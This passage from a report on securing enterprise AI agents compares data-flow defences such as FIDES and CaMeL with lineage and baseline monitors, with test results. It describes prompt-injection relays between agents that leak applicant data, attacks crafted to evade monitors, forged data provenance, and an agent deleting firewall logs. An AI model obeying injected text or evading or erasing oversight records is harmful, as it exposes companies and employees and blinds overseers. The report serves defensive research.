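The notes may determine which branch of the program runs, but they cannot add a branch. The policies in the last step are still needed because an attacker could corrupt a value, such as an address the program takes from the notes.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that lets the planner continue to choose actions as results arrive. FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data. One marks whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the data. Combined data keeps the restrictions of every source. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one file and Bo, Cy and Dee may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both.

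FIDES replaces untrusted text with a variable that the planner can pass to a tool without reading the text. If the next step depends on what the text says, a quarantined model reads it and returns an answer in a restricted form. For example, to decide whether to create a calendar entry, the planner needs only a yes or no on whether an email requests a meeting. An attacker can make that answer wrong but cannot fit an instruction into it.

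### Security and blocked work

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o. They counted 152 genuine successful attacks against an unprotected agent, 20 against an agent with a defence that filtered out unnecessary tools, and none against FIDES with its policies on. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Tasks | Unprotected agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
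|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than an ordinary agent's under the same kinds of policy. A company deciding whether to install FIDES would care more that it completed fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, 50 percent rather than 84 percent on average across the four task sets. A stronger model, o1, used FIDES's variables better and raised the travel score from 41 to 68 percent. But many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies are designed to prevent.

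CaMeL also completes fewer ordinary tasks when its policies are on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Turning policies on reduced the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 66.7 to 37.5 percent using GPT-5.2 and from 70.8 to 37.5 percent using MiMo-v2.5. Attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 completed runs without policies and in none of the 588 with them.

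The result without policies is strong in large part because of the choice of tests. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the program for the user's task would never call. Planning before reading defeats those attacks automatically. It doesn't help when the user tells the agent to follow a file's instructions. In one such task, the planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the untrusted text in the file determined which tools ran.

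Garby and colleagues also found flaws in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when secret data causes the program to change it. If secret data causes the program to leave the variable unchanged, the variable keeps its public label, and anyone who sees that it didn't change learns something about the secret. Garby and colleagues propose a rival design, Randori, with machine-checked proofs that its tracking avoids such errors. Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies.

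### When one protected agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately is not enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, applied CaMeL to each of three cooperating agents. A user asked the orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the records, which contained an injected instruction, and the orchestrator put the summary into its message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the injected text, and the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

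Multi-CaMeL, a proposed repair, sends instructions and data between agents separately. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool, and the data never reaches the receiving agent's planner. This addresses the relay attack in which a finance agent acts on text from an outsider's invoice.

When AgentDojo tasks were divided among several agents, attacks across five models succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so these attacks can no longer show how much the design helps a strong model. The tests ran CaMeL without data policies, so multi-CaMeL's zero success rate doesn't cover attacks that only corrupt a value.

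CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. On a separate set of industrial tasks, applying it to each agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion for those two models by less than one further point. These tests also left the policies off, so they do not show that stronger models avoid the larger losses in the banking tests.

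### The work of writing rules and labels

The computing overhead is comparatively small. DelegateGuard's check takes one or two millionths of a second. FlowSeal, a data-flow defence described in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), adds 37 percent to the running time and $0.017 to the cost of each run, partly through extra calls to a language model. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 33 of the 41 defences it surveys add computing overhead. It also reports that most defences cannot support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads.

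Writing correct rules is harder. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one convenient outside address to the adapter's grants, 30 of their 45 attacks succeeded, although DelegateGuard itself had not changed. Other mistakes stopped legitimate work. Leaving out permission to transmit, for example, blocked all 45 ordinary tasks. A company would notice blocked tasks the same day, but might not notice an overly broad grant until it lost data.

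Labels can be wrong too. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels in their test of FIDES covered every field where an attack would appear. A company can't know those fields in advance. It could mark all outside data as untrusted, which would block more work, or trust some sources and risk including one that an attacker controls. FlowSeal uses a language model to help classify data, and its classifications are sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient.

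### Can these designs stop a false fact?

Suppose the manufacturing company rebuilds its payables agent with these designs. The false notice arrives in the usual mailbox, gives a new account number and contains no hidden instruction.

DelegateGuard would allow the edit because the holder, purpose, operation, label and sink are all permitted. CaMeL's planning model would write a program that takes the account number from the notice and puts it in the supplier's record. An honest notice would lead to the same program with a different number. FIDES would also allow the edit if its policy required only the choice of tool to be trusted. A stricter policy could also require the account number to come from a trusted source, but it would then refuse every genuine change that arrived by email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that keeping untrusted material away from the planner does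 not by itself protect the data the plan handles.

One AgentDojo attack comes close to this case. The user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the contents with a different payment request. Each pairing of task and attack ran nine times against Randori. This one succeeded twice, and those were the only successes in 1,296 attacked runs. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL failed on the same attack in its original evaluation, and that its designers considered it outside the threats they meant to address. Randori could block the attack only by barring all untrusted file contents from such payments, which would also make the user's task impossible.

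Some scores leave out false information. Costa and colleagues do not count an attack as successful if it only changes the text an agent produces, unless that text reveals a secret. A defence could therefore be scored as successful even if the agent's summary gave a clerk a false account number.

Labels can also disappear when a company stores data. Costa and colleagues give a corporate database as an example of a trusted source. If the database stores the false number in the supplier record without its label, the agent preparing next week's payment will treat the number as trusted.

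Data-flow rules can still make it impossible to skip a call-back to the supplier. Randori has a step, called endorsement, that marks an untrusted value as trusted. The company could allow an account number to be endorsed only after an employee had phoned the supplier and recorded the answer. The payment software would reject the new number until that record existed. In Randori as tested, the planning model decides what to endorse, so the company would have to give that decision to the employee.

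## Why must monitoring follow agents, users and data together?

Narrow permissions and data-flow rules still let some harmful actions through, because an agent can misuse the permissions it needs to do its job. A company therefore also has to watch how the agent uses them. Companies often log what software does, what employees do and where data goes in separate systems, and an attack can look ordinary in each one.

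### What each log leaves out

In the auditor example, an agent tried to send a file of raw invoice rows to an auditor who was entitled only to totals. The agent's log would record a valid call to the email tool. The user's log would show an employee making a normal request for an invoice reconciliation, and the data log would show a file going to an approved recipient. An investigator can find the violation only by comparing the employee's restriction with the file's history.

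A joined record has to answer five questions about each consequential action.

| Question | Auditor example | Payables fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | An employee | Nobody inside the company; an email started the task |
| On whose authority? | The employee's, limited to sending totals | The agent's own, to edit supplier records |
| What had the agent read? | A vendor's note containing instructions | An unverified notice about a bank account |
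| What went into the output? | Raw invoice rows | The account number in the notice |
| Where did it go? | To the auditor | Into the supplier record, and a week later into a payment |

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a record that covers much of this. The record stores the user's prompt and every tool call, along with each call's inputs, their sources and the result. A graph built from this data shows how values passed from one call to the next. The company would still have to add who the user was and what they were entitled to delegate. If the agent works through a shared service account, the company may be unable to recover that information later.

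Some evidence may never reach a log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners warn that tools can act outside the boundary of the system that monitors the agent. Collecting more text does not by itself connect an action to its cause, and the agencies also warn that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context produce enormous, repetitive logs from which investigators struggle to extract anything useful.

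### How a lineage monitor works

Lineage is a record of which earlier data a file, message or record was made from. The November 2026 paper by Hossain and colleagues that tested four approval prompts also describes a monitor that tracks lineage and can block actions without asking anyone:

1. A recorder outside the agent's control logs each tool call, its actual inputs and its effects. It does not use the agent's own description of its work.
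2. A tracker links files and other items in a graph. The links mean "derived from", "copied to" or "granted access to".
3. When the agent makes a new file, the file inherits the ancestry of every input.
4. Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the combined effect of the action and the steps before it, and compares that effect with the user's restrictions.

The inheritance rule in the third step is

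L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ),

where z′ is the new file, z₁ to zₖ are its inputs, and L stands for ancestry. The new file's ancestry must include everything in the ancestry of its inputs. Suppose an agent combines a salary table with a holiday calendar and writes a file containing only dates. The file still inherits the salary table's ancestry. This caution prevents an agent from shedding a file's history by rewording the contents.

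The same caution creates a difficulty, because a legitimate file of summary totals is also derived from raw invoice rows. The monitor can't distinguish the report the auditor is allowed to have from the forbidden one by source alone, so it also has to check how the agent made the file.

The monitor returns "unknown" if the record is too incomplete to judge the action, "violation" if the effect breaks one of the user's restrictions, and "allowed" otherwise. Without the "unknown" verdict, it would have to classify actions with missing evidence as either allowed or violations. When Hossain and colleagues used their monitor as a gate, it blocked both violations and unknowns.

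### What the monitor caught

Hossain and colleagues tested the gate on 24 pairs of attacked and harmless scenarios that they had not used during development. Two small open models ran each scenario five times.

| Agent's model | Gate | Attacked runs with an unauthorised effect | Harmless runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 104 of 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 of 120 (5.0%) | 100 of 120 |
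| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 of 120 (48.3%) | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 of 120 (5.8%) | 106 of 120 |

The monitor also assessed 240 scripted decisions, half of them violations. It identified 107 of the 120 violations (89.2 percent), allowed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. Of the 120 harmless actions, it wrongly flagged 5 as violations and returned "unknown" for 2. It caught 95 percent of the violations that were visible in the action itself and 86 percent of the cumulative ones.

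The researchers then removed parts of the monitor or made its job harder. These results come from the Llama agent.

| Version | Cumulative violations detected | False alarms | Unauthorised effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 69 of 80 | 5 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| No links between files | 48 of 80 | 6 of 120 | 18 of 120 |
| No memory of earlier steps | 16 of 80 | 3 of 120 | 31 of 120 |
| No comparison with the user's restrictions | 30 of 80 | 15 of 120 | 27 of 120 |
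| Attacks designed to evade it | 60 of 80 | 5 of 120 | 12 of 120 |
| Incomplete logs | 51 of 80 | 8 of 120 | 8 of 120 |

These removals are the most direct evidence for joining the records. Without the user's restrictions, the monitor missed more than half of the cumulative violations and raised three times as many false alarms, because it could only warn about actions that looked sensitive in general. Without the links between files, it missed 32 of the 80 instead of 11.

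When logs were incomplete, the gate blocked any action it could not evaluate. Few unauthorised effects got through, but the agent completed only 76.7 percent of its harmless runs. Companies with incomplete logs would face the same choice between blocking legitimate work and allowing actions they cannot explain.

The scripted decisions were five variants of each scenario, so they amount to far fewer than 240 independent tests. The researchers also prepared the evasive attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting. Each run had at most 15 actions, so the test does not cover lineage that has to last as long as it would in the payables fraud, where a week passes between the false notice and the payment. To stop that fraud, a monitor would have to keep the account number's history inside the supplier database and apply a rule against paying unverified accounts.

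An attacker may also try to falsify the history. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks that plant a message to make a value appear to come from a trusted source. As a defense, the monitor accepts a source only if a trusted tool returned the value in response to the agent's lookup. It ignores an email that imitates a supplier directory entry because the email is not a response to a lookup. This stopped the tested attacks without adding false alarms. The defense would not help once the false account number was in the directory, because a genuine lookup would return it.

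That monitor raised many false alarms even before anyone attacked its records. It detected 69.0 to 79.9 percent of the AgentDojo attacks, depending on how the researchers classified the tools, and flagged 26.0 to 43.9 percent of harmless cases.

### Baselines for users and agents

Lineage monitoring needs a restriction to check against. A company can look for trouble that no rule covers by using a behavioural baseline, a model of what someone or something usually does. If a payables clerk who normally opens 40 supplier records a day opens 4,000 one day, the system raises an alarm.

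Companies have monitored employees against baselines of normal behaviour for years, with mixed results. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), each person's normal behaviour shifts over time, so analysts who know the organisation have to keep adjusting the baseline. To tell a malicious act from an unusual but legitimate one, they also need to know the person's role, the current task and the data involved. Existing systems produce far more false alarms than analysts can review. The paper proposes that AI agents could do this work across whole organisations, but doesn't demonstrate it.

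Agents seem easier to monitor because their tool calls pass through software that can record them. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that learns an agent's usual sequence of tool calls and the conditions under which each part of the sequence makes sense. The system then checks new runs for steps that are out of order or do not fit the request. In one test, with a simulated procurement agent at a car manufacturer, TraceAegis using the model DeepSeek-V3 found 93.3 percent of the abnormal runs, and 93.0 percent of its alarms were correct. DeepSeek-V3 on its own found 75.7 percent of the abnormal runs.

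Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a working system at a technology company, where testers tampered with the order and content of the agent's steps. TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 anomalies. That count covers only attacks, so it does not show how often TraceAegis would interrupt ordinary work. Some of the researchers work for Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company.

Neither kind of check would find much wrong with the payables fraud, because the agent handles a legitimate change of bank details the same way.

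Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much worse a detector performs when it is given only the outline of a session, such as the names of the tools and the length of their answers. Zavrak used AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and detectors limited to the outline reached about 0.64. The best detector with access to the text of the inputs and answers reached 0.975.

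The best detector still flagged 7.1 percent of ordinary sessions. In another set of tests, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the same method caught 64.3 percent of attacks and flagged 27.4 percent of ordinary sessions. When an attacker changed only the inputs to a tool, such as a file path, one of Zavrak's detectors caught 36.8 percent of 57 cases. The payables fraud resembles this kind of attack, since only one account number differs from an honest update.

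### Why a changing agent has no stable normal

A company can compare an agent's current behaviour with a fixed description or with its behaviour in recent weeks. A fixed description becomes outdated when the company installs a new model, adds a tool or gives the agent a different kind of work, and the system then raises alarms about legitimate changes. A description that updates itself will come to treat an attacker's changes as normal if they are gradual enough. The Five Eyes agencies note that the same prompt can lead an agent to take different actions on different occasions, which makes either comparison harder.

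*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) shows that an agent's behaviour can change substantially without breaking a rule. In one simulation, low-risk reading and searching fell from 72 to 26 percent of an agent's actions, while writing and sending rose from 20 to 70 percent. Every action was permitted, so the permission check raised no alert. A monitor that compared the agent with a snapshot from its first 50 steps detected the change. Across several such tests, detection took between 9 and 258 steps.

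Fernandez also offers a proof that checks on single actions cannot reveal whether the agent still behaves as it did when the company approved it. The proof is sound in outline but proves little beyond its assumption that enforcement looks at each action alone. Fernandez says every practical system works this way, but data-flow designs such as CaMeL use the history of a value to decide whether to allow a call. The experiments were mostly simulations, and Fernandez's company works on agent governance. Because the drift was added deliberately, the experiments cannot show how often the monitor would flag a legitimate change.

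New tools also cause trouble for trained detectors. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found that once about half of an agent's calls went to tools absent from the training data, detectors that had looked better did worse than ones that had ranked below them. A company that chose a detector because it won a benchmark, then connected its agent to many new tools, might have chosen the wrong one. Training the detectors with some tool names hidden removed most of the problem.

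Detectors did worse when moved to different data. Those trained on one collection of agent sessions scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on another, which is no better than guessing. One of these designs had scored 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues trained and tested it on sessions from the second collection. They suggest that such detectors partly learn the quirks of a dataset, such as the fixed wording of its attacks. Zavrak found a similar effect in a detector that was given only the outline of each session. It scored 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, and 0.640 when they did not.

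Abbasi and colleagues had better results with AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. They did not train it on either collection, and it scored 0.930 on the second. It uses the user's request as well as the agent's actions, which may be why it transfers better than a detector trained only on one agent's usual behavior.

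All these figures measure performance only on test collections or on attacks that the testers created. A vendor's claim to catch 95 percent of attacks is even weaker evidence unless it comes with the false-alarm rate on ordinary work. Even then, the buyer needs to know whether the rate holds for its own agents and tools.

### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

Published tests of detectors contain a far higher share of attacks than a company is likely to see. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the samples in tests that also included normal behaviour. None of the evaluations varied that share. When Abbasi and colleagues assumed that attackers had hijacked 2 percent of sessions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 gave 12.2 false alarms for every true one, so about 7.6 percent of its alarms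 were correct. AlignmentCheck, running on an open model, did only slightly better, at about 9.6 percent.

An invented company shows why. Suppose its agents take 50,000 actions a day, of which 5 are harmful. A detector catches 95 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. On an average day it produces

5 × 0.95 = 4.75 true alarms and 49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500 false ones.

Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is correct. If analysts spend five minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes about 42 hours of work a day.

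The company could require two more signals before it alerts anyone. Say one of them fires on 80 percent of harmful actions and 5 percent of harmless ones, and the other on 80 percent and 10 percent. If the signals are independent, the expected numbers are

5 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 3 true alarms and 49,995 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 2.5 false ones.

More than half the alarms are now correct, and an analyst can investigate all of them in a morning. But the company misses about 2 of the 5 harmful actions, whereas the single detector missed almost none. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) finds the same trade-off in systems that screen people. Requiring more matches quickly reduces the number of innocent people flagged, but beyond a certain point the system also misses many of its intended targets.

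The improvement depends heavily on the signals being independent. At month-end, a finance department handles more invoices than usual, its agents use tools they rarely need, and more files leave the company. All three signals may then fire on the same legitimate work. If half of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second signal, and half of those set off the third, 125 false alarms remain instead of 2.5. In the worst case, all 500 remain, and requiring the additional signals only causes more attacks to be missed.

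Dependence between the signals matters less for true alarms. With the same individual detection rates, the three signals together would catch between 2.75 and 4 of the 5 harmful actions, however their successes overlap. But an attacker who learns what the company monitors can lower those rates too, for example by keeping a theft within the agent's usual hours and amounts.

Monitoring should follow agents, users and data together partly because two detectors that read the same agent log will probably be wrong about the same events. Alerts for an unusual tool call, a request outside an employee's normal duties and a file derived from forbidden data rely on different evidence, so their false alarms should coincide less often. They will not be fully independent, since one busy day can affect all three. A company would have to measure the overlap on its own ordinary work before relying on agreement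 among the alerts.

Limiting which actions the detector checks may help more than adding signals. Suppose all 5 harmful actions are among 500 that change a payment destination or send data outside the company. If the original detector checked only those 500, it would give about 5 false alarms and still catch nearly all the harmful actions. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this approach for defences against impersonation. In its example, a defence stops 90 percent of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1 percent of honest interactions. If 1 interaction in 100 is an attack, 47.6 percent of the defence's interventions are correct. If 1 in 1,000 is an attack, only about 8 percent would be correct.

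With this shortcut, the company would miss any harmful action outside the 500. Sensitive actions also probably set off more false alarms than routine ones. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, between 3.9 and 11.7 percent of alarms were correct, depending only on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

The agencies' guidance on agents includes a long list of monitoring practices. Most of them concern one of the three kinds of record, or the protection of the logs themselves:

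- Agents: log prompts, tool calls, use of memory, decisions and actions. Compare the agent's current objectives with the approved ones, and look for differences between what it states it will do and what it does.
- Identities: log every change to an identity or its privileges, and check regularly for impersonation and mistakes in configuration.
- Data: record which tools the system used and what information it retrieved.
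- Logs: give agents no write access to them, and hold any request to delete them until a person has approved it.
- Response: use rules or behavioural baselines to trigger an alert or pause the agent, and combine automated analysis with human review.

Either rule about logs would have stopped the update agent in the guidance from deleting the firewall logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check an agent's reports against system logs. This fits the calculation above, provided the systems use different evidence.

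The list comes close to a joined record but omits something important, which is where data goes after an agent retrieves it. A retrieval log shows that the agent opened the raw invoices, but not that the invoices went into report.csv. The guidance also gives no detection rates or acceptable numbers of false alarms, so a company could follow every item and still not know whether its monitoring works. It recommends both comprehensive logs and economical storage, which leaves each organisation to decide which records it can do without.

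### Work that crosses organisations

Other organizations often hold part of the evidence. In the payables fraud, the attacker might have used the supplier's real mailbox. The supplier's mail service could then have a record of a strange login, and the receiving bank would know who opened the account, but the manufacturer would have only a message from a familiar address.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this a broken attribution chain, in which investigators cannot join records from different organisations. It proposes a shared way to identify agents and the principals behind them, and a shared log that reveals any tampering. Each organisation would also sign the record of its own agents' actions with a cryptographic key. The signature prevents the organisation from later submitting a different version unnoticed, but it does not prove that the record is true.

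Even perfect records of individual cases can miss a pattern across them. If a criminal sends false notices to 30 customers of the same supplier, each customer sees only one change of bank details, which is unremarkable. *Risks and Controls* recommends that all participants combine their data for shared monitoring and agree to report incidents to each other. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payment network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. But those banks already had a common network and strong reasons to cooperate, which a manufacturer and its hundreds of suppliers may not have.

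*Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that AI platforms may have deep, legitimate access to the data of hundreds of clients. Each client can log what the platform does with that client's data, but cannot see what it does elsewhere.

Companies can also miss agents running on their own laptops. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) examines agents that employees run there without approval. The typical user means well, wants to work faster and may not know that the company has a policy. Agents that employees write themselves are especially hard to find, because they may have no product name, installer or digital signature. Such an agent can use the employee's access to mail and files unnoticed if the company monitors only the agents it knows about.

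### Does joined monitoring mean surveillance of employees?

A record of who asked for what and when, and what happened next, is also a detailed account of an employee's working day. People confide in AI assistants and ask them questions they would not ask a manager. A system installed to catch attackers could easily be used to measure productivity or find out who is looking for another job.

False alarms strengthen this objection. At the invented company, a single detector would raise 500 false alarms a day, each giving analysts a reason to read the records of people who had done nothing wrong. Better detection would therefore protect privacy as well as save time.

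The law limits such monitoring in many places. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires employers to have a lawful basis and a specific purpose for processing personal data, and to collect only the data needed for that purpose. It also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, which could include dismissing someone because of an alarm. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee whose employer had monitored private messages. The court considered whether the employee had received notice, how far the monitoring went and whether a less intrusive method would have been enough. New York State requires private employers to give new employees written notice if they monitor email or internet use. A multinational company may therefore be unable to combine the same records everywhere.

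One reply is that lineage monitoring does not require anyone to read every conversation. A record that report.csv came from the raw invoices can consist of file identifiers and links. The company could store employees' names separately and reveal a name only when a second person agrees that an alarm should be investigated. It could also delete the records after a fixed period and forbid managers from using them in performance reviews.

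But privacy limits can weaken detection. Zavrak notes that when privacy rules prevent a company from inspecting content, it may have to rely on the outline of each session, which was only modestly better than guessing in those tests. The Frontier Model Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring as an open research problem, particularly for long tasks that involve several agents. Lineage links may reduce the conflict between privacy and detection, but Hossain and colleagues did not test how much text their monitor could do without.

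The conflict is sharpest when the danger comes from employees who trust an agent too much. An engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* connected recent cloud outages to developers who had given agents too much freedom and reviewed their work less and less carefully. To detect such overtrust, a company has to monitor how people respond to agents, for instance by timing how long a clerk spends on each payment before releasing it. Department-wide results would show a general decline in attention without singling anyone out, but they would not identify a clerk who approves everything.

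Employees can also benefit from a record that links agents, users and data. If an outside email caused an agent working under an employee's login to send out a confidential file, the record of what the agent had read could clear the employee. The record protects employees much less if only the employer can see it, so they should be able to consult it when the company accuses them.
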